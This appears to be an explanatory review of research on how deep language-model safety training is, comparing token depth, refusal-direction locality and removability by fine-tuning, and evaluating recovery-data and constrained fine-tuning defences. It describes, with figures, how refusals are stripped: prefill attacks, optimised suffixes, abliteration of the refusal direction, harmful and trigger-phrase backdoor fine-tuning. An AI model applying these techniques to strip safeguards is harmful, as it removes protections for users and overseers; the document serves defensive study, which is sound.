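# Whether interventions that deepen a language model's alignment on one measure deepen it on others

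## The four interventions and the three measures of depth

A large language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one, appends it and repeats. Developers first train a *base model* on an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to turn down harmful ones. The part of this later training that deals with harm is called safety training. It mainly produces *refusal*, as when a user asks for help breaking into a house and the model replies that it cannot help. Developers produce refusal by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and by reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, which make the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that earned better ratings. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing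 model on a smaller dataset. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fine-tune it, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

Researchers measure how well a model's refusal holds by attacking it. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests the model complies with under a given attack. Every ASR depends on a judge that decides what counts as compliance, and judges differ a good deal. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites agreement with human labels of 0.37 for keyword matching and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. ASRs from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable, though those from the same paper usually are.

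A model can refuse nearly everything on a benchmark and still stop refusing after a small change. Researchers call such safety training shallow, which can mean at least three things: it affects only the opening of a reply, it is confined to a few weights or directions inside the model, or a little more fine-tuning undoes it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with the opening of the reply in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, but they added that depth "may be multi-dimensional". These definitions don't imply that a model whose alignment is deep in one sense is also deep in the others.

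### Token depth

Token depth is how far into a reply safety training still changes what the model produces. One way to measure it is to compare the model after safety training (the *aligned* model) with its base model, position by position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

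Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply before token $k$, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The sum is zero where the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose refusals an attack had disabled, write harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then measured the probabilities that the base and safety-trained versions of a model assigned to each token of these fixed answers. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open-weight models from Meta and Google, the two versions' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than over the rest. Safety training had changed how a reply starts but left the continuation of a harmful answer largely unchanged.

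On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Two base models with no safety training also rarely gave harmful replies when they had to start with a similar phrase. Requiring replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the Llama-2 base model's rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the Gemma base model's from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining already makes a refusal the natural continuation of an apology, so safety training can get most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely.

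Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case that makes the weakness exact. Let $h$ be a harmful reply and $h_1$ its first token. Suppose training drives the probability of $h_1$ to 0 and leaves the probability of everything after it at 1:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

This model never gives the harmful reply when asked normally, so a benchmark will score it as perfectly safe, but anyone who can place $h_1$ at the start of the reply will get the rest every time. The KL curve shows that the model's alignment is only one token deep. If the base model gave $h_1$ a probability of 0.9 and training spread that mass over the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, at the first token and 0 at every later one.

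Prefilling is the behavioural version of the same test. The tester starts the model's reply with text the model did not choose and watches whether it continues or recovers. Using the opening tokens of their harmful answers, Qi and colleagues found these rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The rate was close to zero without any prefill. A five-token prefill raised it about three-quarters as much as a forty-token prefill did, as expected if the safeguard is mostly in the first few token positions.

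Models newer than Llama-2 are also vulnerable to prefill attacks. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of harmful prefill cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% on models that included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which they class as strongly deep-aligned, fell below 25% after 100 tokens. They counted refusals by keyword within the next 50 tokens, so a model that refused later, or in unusual words, would be scored as failing to refuse. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefill on recent open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if any of five variants worked, so their success rates are higher than a single attempt would give. The most effective kind of prefill succeeded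 on 74% to over 90% of requests for five of the six large models they feature, and on about a third for the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

In the same experiments, a generic phrase of agreement averaged only 19.6% across the six models, while the most effective kind of prefill averaged 73.7%. A prefill's content can matter more than its length, so a prefilling score depends on the text chosen as much as on the number of tokens.

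KL divergence registers any difference from the base model, whether or not it relates to safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer. Both its aligned model and the unaligned one used for comparison differed sharply from the base model from the first token and stayed apart from it throughout, because the base model starts answering at once. A high late divergence can therefore reflect a new reply format. *SAVeR²* (2026) checks for this by also plotting the curve on ordinary, harmless data, where the divergence should stay low if the change is specific to safety, and it did. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of a ratio, computed for each token of an unsafe reply, of the unaligned model's probability for that token to the aligned model's. This is positive only where the aligned model makes the token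 less likely. The paper's training method raised the average over positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. Where KL and prefilling disagree, prefilling deserves more weight because it tests what the model does.

### Weight locality

Weight locality is how few weights, neurons or activation directions carry the safety behaviour. To measure it, researchers remove a small number of these and check whether the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. They check the other abilities because a badly damaged network also stops refusing.

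One form of removal is pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero; Boyi Wei and colleagues used it to isolate safety-critical weights that, by Young's summary, make up about 3% of parameters. The other common form works on activations, the numbers that flow through the model as it processes a prompt. At each token position a model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged this vector over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. They did so at many layers and positions and kept the single difference that controlled refusal best. That difference is the *refusal direction*. Writing $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one, they removed it from every activation $x$:

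$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$, and the formula subtracts only that component. Editing the weights so that the model cannot write along $\hat{r}$ has the same effect permanently. Practitioners call this edit *abliteration*.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Most edited models scored about as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, but accuracy consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

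How complete the removal looks depends on the model and on the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Without a system prompt, ASR on the HarmBench benchmark after the edit was 79.9% for Llama-2 7B and 62.9% for Llama-2 70B. With the default prompt, it was 22.6% and 4.4%. Qwen 72B barely changed, at 79.2% without the prompt and 78.0% with it. Someone who holds the weights can drop the system prompt, so the figures without it are the fairer measure of what the edit can do. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof that each model they studied has a direction with this effect. They say that their way of finding it is probably not the best one, and that what it represents (refusal, harm, danger) remains unclear.

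Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal or another kind of non-compliance, including questions that lack necessary information and requests for things a model cannot do. Many of the directions were far from parallel. Removing the safety direction still caused a collapse in safety refusals, the kind that safety training is mostly about, but 30% to 50% of refusals survived in the categories unrelated to safety.

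It is unclear whether newer models spread refusal more widely. Young compared an earlier and a later release in each of five pairs of open-weight models. After direction-based removal, the later release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the earlier one, and only the increase in the OLMo family clearly exceeded run-to-run variation. Young also lists other reasons refusals can survive removal: architectural changes can weaken an edit, later layers can partly compensate for it, and poorly chosen prompts can make the estimate of the direction inaccurate. A failed removal is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one about where refusal is located in a model.

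### Removability

Removability is how little further fine-tuning it takes to undo the safety behaviour. The tester fine-tunes the model and measures ASR after a given number of gradient steps (updates of the weights). Qi and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. With 64 examples per step, six steps amount to fewer than four passes over the 100 pairs.

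Training on harmless data can also raise this rate. Ten steps on Samsum, a collection of dialogues with summaries, raised it to 22.1% for the same model, and more than 600 steps raised it only slightly further, to 25.5%. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, training on Samsum raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, though training on harmful examples raised it to 81.6%. The comparison between the two models isn't clean, because Gemma's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was a quarter as large.

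Such settings can change the results substantially. In another set of runs on Samsum, with no defence, Llama-2-7B-Chat ended at 23.4% under ordinary fine-tuning and at 3.8% when the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. Because an attacker can choose the settings that work, a claim that a model resists fine-tuning is only as reliable as the range of attacks used to test it.

Removability and token depth appear to be connected. When Qi and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the aligned one, the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. More recently, in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's confidence in a set of safety-related tokens, including "cannot", fell along with its safety score. This is a correlation, but Qi and colleagues argue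 that shallow token depth is likely a cause of easy removal. If they are right, training that reaches further into the reply should also make the safeguard harder to remove by fine-tuning, which can be tested.

### The interventions

Four interventions have received most of the attention.

- *Recovery-data augmentation* trains the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and its target is token depth.
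- *Constrained early-token fine-tuning* changes the loss used in later fine-tuning so that the first few reply tokens cannot drift far from the aligned model, and its target is removability.
- *Representation rerouting* (RR), the main method among the so-called circuit breakers, trains the model's internal states on harmful text to be orthogonal (at right angles) to their original values, and since it acts on harmful text wherever in a reply that text occurs, token depth is the nearest of the three measures.
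- *Tamper-resistant training* (TAR) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its safeguard survives real ones, and its target is removability.

Recovery data, RR and TAR change the model before release, while constrained early-token fine-tuning limits how later fine-tuning can change it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can apply the constrained loss to its customers' training, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, and it then has no effect.

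None of the four interventions targets weight locality, one of the three measures of depth. The only methods designed for it belong to a looser family, which trains refusal so that it no longer depends on one direction or a small set of weights.

### Transfer, dissociation and relative reduction

An intervention's *on-target* measure is the one it was designed to improve, and its *off-target* measures are any others researchers test it on. *Transfer* is an on-target gain followed by an off-target gain. *Dissociation* is an on-target gain followed by no change or a loss on an off-target measure. An intervention that doesn't improve its on-target measure is evidence of neither.

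Comparing gains across tests requires a common scale, because the attacks start from very different success rates. The relative reduction is

$$\frac{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after}}{\text{ASR before}}$$

where "before" is the rate that an attack reaches on the model without the intervention and "after" is the rate that the same attack reaches with it. The system-prompt figures from Arditi and colleagues show what the scale adds. Restoring the default prompt lowered ASR by 57.3 percentage points on Llama-2 7B and by 58.5 on Llama-2 70B, nearly the same amount. The relative reductions are 72% and 93%, and they reflect the fact that the smaller model still complied with more than a fifth of the requests while the larger complied with fewer than one in twenty.

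The relative reduction in ASR is misleading when ASR starts low. A fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but may be noise. A rise in ASR gives a negative value, which counts as a loss. Many studies of the refusal direction report the share of refusals that survive instead of ASR. This share and ASR need not sum to 100%, because an edited model can produce text that neither refuses nor helps.

The open question is then what belongs in the cells with a question mark:

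| Intervention | Token depth | Weight locality | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery-data augmentation | on-target | ? | ? |
| Constrained early-token fine-tuning | ? | ? | on-target |
| Representation rerouting | on-target (nearest) | ? | ? |
| Tamper-resistant training | ? | ? | on-target |
| Methods that spread refusal | ? | on-target | ? |

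## Training on recoveries from harmful openings

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because it scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening. This leaves training with nothing to penalise after the first few words. Qi and colleagues suggest that this explains low token depth, and they propose constructing the missing examples artificially.

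### How the method works

Each safety example is a triplet of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. Standard safety training raises the probability of $r$ given $x$. Recovery-data augmentation also raises the probability of $r$ given $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$. The resulting reply begins the first step of some harmful instructions, breaks off and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". Neither a human writer nor the model would be likely to produce such a reply, because it isn't coherent English.

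Half the time the cut point $k$ is 0, and the example is an ordinary refusal. The rest of the time $k$ is a random whole number from 1 to 100, with each value equally likely. The full loss has two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\; k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $D_H$ is the set of triplets, $D_B$ is a set of harmless instructions $x'$ with ordinary answers $y'$, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The safety term counts only the tokens of the refusal. The harmful opening is context, so the model isn't trained to write it. The loss penalises the harmful continuation only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely, which leaves less probability for other continuations.

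Llama-2's original safety-training pipeline isn't public, so Qi and colleagues couldn't include recoveries in that training. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, an approach they describe as suboptimal. They collected 256 harmful instructions, mostly from an existing set of prompts that testers had written to provoke harmful replies, and made sure none appeared in the test sets. They generated the refusals with the original model and the harmful replies with a copy whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning.

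The harmless set helps preserve the model's usefulness. It pairs instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction-following dataset, with the original model's own answers, so this term rewards the model for staying as it was. Each batch held 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and training made ten passes over the safety set, or about 160 updates. If every pass used fresh cut points, the model trained on roughly 1,280 replies with harmful openings, or about 13 for each value of $k$, which is very little data for safety training.

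Training on recoveries slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Gains within a reply

As intended, the training made the KL divergence from the base model much higher on later tokens of harmful answers, and prefilling mostly stopped working. Qi and colleagues tried two other kinds of attack. One, GCG, runs an automated search for a string of text that, when added to a request, makes an agreeable opening more likely. The other tries many settings for how tokens are drawn from the model's probabilities and counts the worst reply.

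| Attack | Test set | ASR, original | ASR, augmented | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% | 94% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% | 94% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
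| Changed decoding | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Changed decoding | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |

Memorisation alone doesn't explain the prefilling gain, because the test requests were new to the model and the harmful openings came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than the jailbroken Llama-2 that wrote the training ones. But all four prefill lengths were within the range of opening lengths used in training, so the results don't cover prefills longer than 100 tokens.

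Suffix attacks held up best against the new training. One likely reason is that the search adapts the suffix to each model, while a prefill is fixed text. Qi and colleagues also deliberately chose a pessimistic measure for these attacks. Because the search often fails, they averaged the three most successful of ten runs.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the same kind of training with longer harmful prefills and on a second model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. With a prefill of 500 tokens, five times the longest in the original recipe, the ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks. The recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61%, so the training generalises well past the lengths in the original recipe, though the model still continues about half of the harmful replies at 500 tokens.

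The results against rewritten and optimised prompts were much less consistent. Zhang and colleagues averaged ASR over four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Recovery training cut this average from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma-2. Most of the reduction on Gemma-2 came against GCG, where ASR fell from 56% to 18%. Against AutoDAN, which rewrites the prompt in fluent language, it rose from 92% to 94%.

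The Gemma results may reflect how the two kinds of attack differ. A suffix attack leaves the harmful request visible and tries to make the model begin by agreeing, which is the failure that recovery training addresses. A rewritten prompt can disguise the request, so the model may not detect any harm to recover from. But the same training cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2 from 58% to 2%, so this difference can't fully explain the results. Llama-2 may have had stronger safety training to begin with.

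Zhang and colleagues also found that recovery training made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, so some of its greater robustness could come from a general readiness to refuse. Gemma-2's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words, instead fell from 14.0% to 12.8% after the training.

### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Removability is an off-target measure for this method. Qi and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the augmented model and the original model on the same six datasets, three of them harmful. The first harmful set is the 100 harmful examples from their earlier removability test. The second, the identity-shifting set, contains no harmful answers but trains the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent that always opens by agreeing. The third, the backdoor set, mixes 100 ordinary refusals with 100 harmful answers to requests that contain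 a trigger phrase, so that the model stays safe until someone uses the phrase. The other three datasets train harmless tasks: summarising dialogues (Samsum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

They ran every experiment with and without learning-rate warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Each cell below gives the original model's ASR, the augmented model's ASR, and the relative reduction.

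| Fine-tuning data | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% → 55.2% (38%) | 89.4% → 51.5% (42%) |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% → 53.9% (32%) | 44.8% → 37.0% (17%) |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% → 80.0% (12%) | 80.5% → 83.6% (−4%) |
| Samsum | 23.4% → 2.1% (91%) | 3.8% → 0.6% (84%) |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% → 3.8% (75%) | 3.3% → 1.5% (55%) |
| GSM8K | 3.3% → 0.9% (73%) | 2.9% → 0.9% (69%) |

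Without warmup, the training improves every measure somewhat, but it helps far less against deliberate attacks than on the measure it targets. The relative reduction in failures was about 94% for a ten-token prefill, 38% for training on harmful examples and 12% for the backdoor. The safeguard is still easy to remove, since it fails on 55% of requests after training on 100 examples.

The backdoor gain disappears with warmup. The augmented model then does three points worse than the original, but no run-to-run variation is given for either figure, so the difference is best read as no change. An attacker can try both settings, so the best attack on each model also matters. For the backdoor, the best attack reaches 90.9% on the original model and 83.6% on the augmented one, a relative reduction of 8%. For harmful examples, the relative reduction is still 38%, because warmup made little difference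 to either model. This is the most reliable sign of transfer in the table.

Without the trigger, the backdoored models remained fairly safe, at 7.6% for the original and 3.9% for the augmented model without warmup. The attack seems to teach the model an exception to refusal while leaving its other refusals mostly intact. Recovery training gives the model practice at turning back from harmful text in general, which apparently did little to stop it from learning a narrow exception.

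The large relative reductions in ASR on the harmless tasks should be interpreted cautiously. On Samsum, warmup alone gives the original model a relative reduction of 84% without extra safety training, compared with 91% for the augmented model without warmup. When both models have warmup, the original gives harmful replies to 3.8% of 330 requests on Samsum and the augmented model to 0.6%, or roughly a dozen replies compared with two. The augmented model's lower ASR doesn't come from a failure to learn the tasks, since without warmup it scored 52.4 on Samsum and 42.0 on GSM8K, compared with 51.7 and 41.7 for the original.

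All these figures are ASRs after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so a lower rate could mean that the safeguard holds or only that it fails more slowly. There is reason to suspect slower failure when the fine-tuning examples are harmful. Fine-tuning on a complete harmful answer trains every token, including the late ones, so it trains the model against refusing at all the positions where recovery training taught it to refuse. Greater depth therefore gives the attack more to undo without protecting any of it from fine-tuning.

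### Extra safety training as a rival explanation

Qi and colleagues compared the augmented model with the untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the two differ in more than token depth. The augmented model went through about 160 additional updates, and half of its safety examples had $k=0$, which makes them plain refusals. Some or all of its gain under fine-tuning could therefore come from additional refusal training. Comparing it with a model trained on the same 256 requests and the same harmless data, for the same number of updates but with $k$ fixed at 0, would isolate the effect of depth.

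This matters less for prefilling, because plain refusals alone seem unlikely to teach a model to stop after 40 tokens of harmful text, and because the KL divergence rose at the later positions, where the recoveries act. The rival explanation is much more plausible for removability, especially on harmless data. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning does its damage through the first few tokens. A chat model is very likely to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in Samsum and SQL Create Context have no such opening. The mismatch causes large early updates at the positions where refusals also begin, and these updates may disrupt the refusals.

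If that account is right, anything that shrinks the early updates or makes refusal openings more robust should help, even if it doesn't deepen alignment past the opening tokens. Warmup shrinks the early updates and removes most of the damage. Plain refusal examples could make the openings more robust.

On the other hand, the $k=0$ examples can't have taught the model much that was new, because the original model wrote the refusals in the training set and was already likely to give them. Still, ten passes over 256 of its own refusals could make their opening words more probable, and that increase may be enough to survive a few hundred steps of training on dialogue summaries. The data don't settle the matter, so it is unsafe to treat the Samsum result as evidence that depth itself protects a model.

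Qi and colleagues saw no consistent improvement over the constraint alone when they combined the recoveries with constrained early-token fine-tuning, so this result doesn't help to separate the two explanations.

### Whether the added depth survives fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues' tests don't show whether fine-tuning removes the depth itself, meaning the model's ability to recover after a harmful opening. They measured their fine-tuned models with ordinary requests, which show only whether a model still refuses when asked normally.

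Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After 50 steps, the model's refusal rate following a 100-token harmful prefill had fallen from about 90% to about 10%. Alpaca contains harmless instructions and answers, so the fine-tuning undid the recovery training without a deliberate attack. The recovery training had also used Alpaca's instructions, but it paired them with the model's own answers, which kept its behaviour stable.

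This result is compatible with the low Samsum figures, because a model can lose its ability to recover from a harmful opening and still begin with a refusal when asked normally. The studies also used different models, and Alpaca may weaken refusal more than Samsum does, because it trains the model to follow all kinds of instructions, not just to summarise. The keyword scoring could also have missed some slower recoveries. Even so, a fall of 80 percentage points in 50 steps is large, and it shows that further fine-tuning can easily remove the gain in recovery that this training produces.

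Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, Any-Depth Alignment, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chat software places a short marker before each reply to show that the assistant's turn has begun. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after this marker, so the defence inserts it again in the middle of a reply. In one version, the software does this at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If the model refuses there, the software stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the reply. Under the 500-token prefill, this raised Gemma-2's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, well above what recovery training had achieved.

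The other version feeds the model's internal activations at the inserted marker to a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold), which classifies the text so far as harmful or not without waiting for the model to write anything. The classifier flagged nearly 100% of harmful replies across the open-weight models tested, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still caught more than 99% of harmful replies with 100-token prefills on Gemma-2. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and close to 100% on Llama-2.

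The contrast with the recovery-trained model suggests that fine-tuning leaves information about harm largely intact but breaks the connection between that information and refusal. However, a classifier can only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and a classifier's flag is not a refusal written by the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the classifier out, so as a defence it is far more useful to a company that hosts a model than to one that publishes the weights.

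### Other methods that reach further into the reply

Recovery-data augmentation uses one cut point per example, so each pass trains the model to turn back at one place in a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which trains the model to turn back at many places. One part of the method is close to that of Qi and colleagues and trains the model on a refusal that follows a harmful opening of random length. The other part trains the model to start a refusal at each position in a whole harmful reply, so a 200-token reply gives about 200 examples of turning back.

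Training can also have deeper effects without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and makes the safe one more likely relative to the other. The loss covers the whole unsafe reply, so it can act on late tokens as well as early ones, but ordinary DPO had a comparatively weak effect on late tokens. The paper's method, Staged-Competence, trains on easy pairs first and moves to hard ones over three stages. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer is already closer to the safe reply. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference point for the next.

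This produced the rise in late-token suppression described earlier. It also lowered attack success rates under a 20-token prefill compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. These relative reductions of 30%, 61% and 55% are noticeably smaller than those of Qi and colleagues, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable, partly because the judge in the newer work read the forced opening along with the continuation, so a reply that began harmfully and then stopped could still count as harmful.

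The main experiments in this work started from abliterated models, whose refusal direction had already been removed. These models were well suited to testing whether the new refusals are harder to remove than the old ones, but the paper doesn't include such a test. Its safety tests were three benchmarks of harmful requests and five jailbreak attacks, none of which changes the model's weights. They didn't include fine-tuning attacks, pruning or a second removal of the refusal direction. All of the new safety behaviour came from a rank-16 LoRA update, a deliberately low-dimensional change, to two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. Evidently, a large effect on late tokens doesn't require a large or widely spread change to the weights.

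For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, depth can also mean that both the reasoning and the final answer are safe. *SAVeR²* trains for this with reinforcement learning. Another language model grades each response on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The method also adjusts each safety update so that it doesn't conflict with the update for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

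On a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 24.6% to 77.9% for safe reasoning and from 71.8% to 98.9% for safe answers. In a comparison run, reinforcement learning with a single reward for whether the response was safe raised safe answers almost as much, to 98.8%, but safe reasoning only to 27.3%. A benchmark that scored only answers would have shown almost no difference between the two methods. The full method also raised safe reasoning in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, from 38.0% to 73.0%.

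The main experiments in *SAVeR²* cover harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. They don't include fine-tuning attacks or pruning, so they provide no evidence on whether safer reasoning is harder to remove.

Weight locality is the least explored measure for these methods. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report pruning a recovery-trained model or removing its refusal direction. The result is hard to predict. Recovery training might teach a model to activate its existing refusal direction at later positions, which would add token depth but leave the model just as vulnerable to abliteration. It might instead build refusal mechanisms that don't depend on that direction. A later kind of training tries to force this second outcome by ablating the refusal direction while the model learns to recover.

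## Constraining the first tokens during later fine-tuning

Recovery training tries to extend refusal past the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening itself. If the first few tokens carry most of a model's safety, a developer can try to preserve that safety by stopping later fine-tuning from changing those tokens. To do this, they replaced the loss that fine-tuning minimises.

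### How the loss works

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$ of an example reply, this loss is the sum of $-\log p_t$ over the reply. Minimising it keeps making every training token likelier, however improbable it was before. The constrained loss compares $p_t$ with $q_t$, the probability that a frozen copy of the aligned model gives to the same token:

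$$\text{loss for one reply}=\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left[1+\left(\frac{q_t}{p_t}\right)^{\beta_t}\right]$$

The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strong the constraint is at position $t$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for every later token.

The gradient is easier to interpret than the loss. At each token it equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight:

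$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t=\log q_t-\log p_t$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t$ is 0, the weight is 1 and the update is an ordinary one. As a training token becomes likelier than it was in the aligned model, $\Delta_t$ turns negative and the weight shrinks. When the token is $e$ (about 2.7) times likelier, $\Delta_t=-1$, and the weight is about 0.24 at $\beta=2$ but 0.95 at $\beta=0.1$. For a token that has become $R$ times likelier, the weight works out as $2/(1+R^{\beta})$:

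| Token is now likelier by a factor of | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

Because the weight depends on a ratio, it restrains harmful openings much more than ordinary ones. Suppose the aligned model gives a suitable first word of a summary a probability of 10%. Raising that to 50% makes the word five times as likely, and the weight at the first position is still 0.62. If the first word of a harmful answer starts at 0.001%, raising it to 50% makes it 50,000 times as likely, and the weight falls below 0.01.

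Qi and colleagues also work out the loss at both extremes of $\beta_t$. As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t,0)$, which is zero once the training token is at least as likely as it was in the aligned model. Raising the token's probability further then doesn't reduce the loss.

### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

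Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same six datasets they had used with the recovery-trained model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning, with and without learning-rate warmup.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warmup | Constrained | Constrained, warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
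| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

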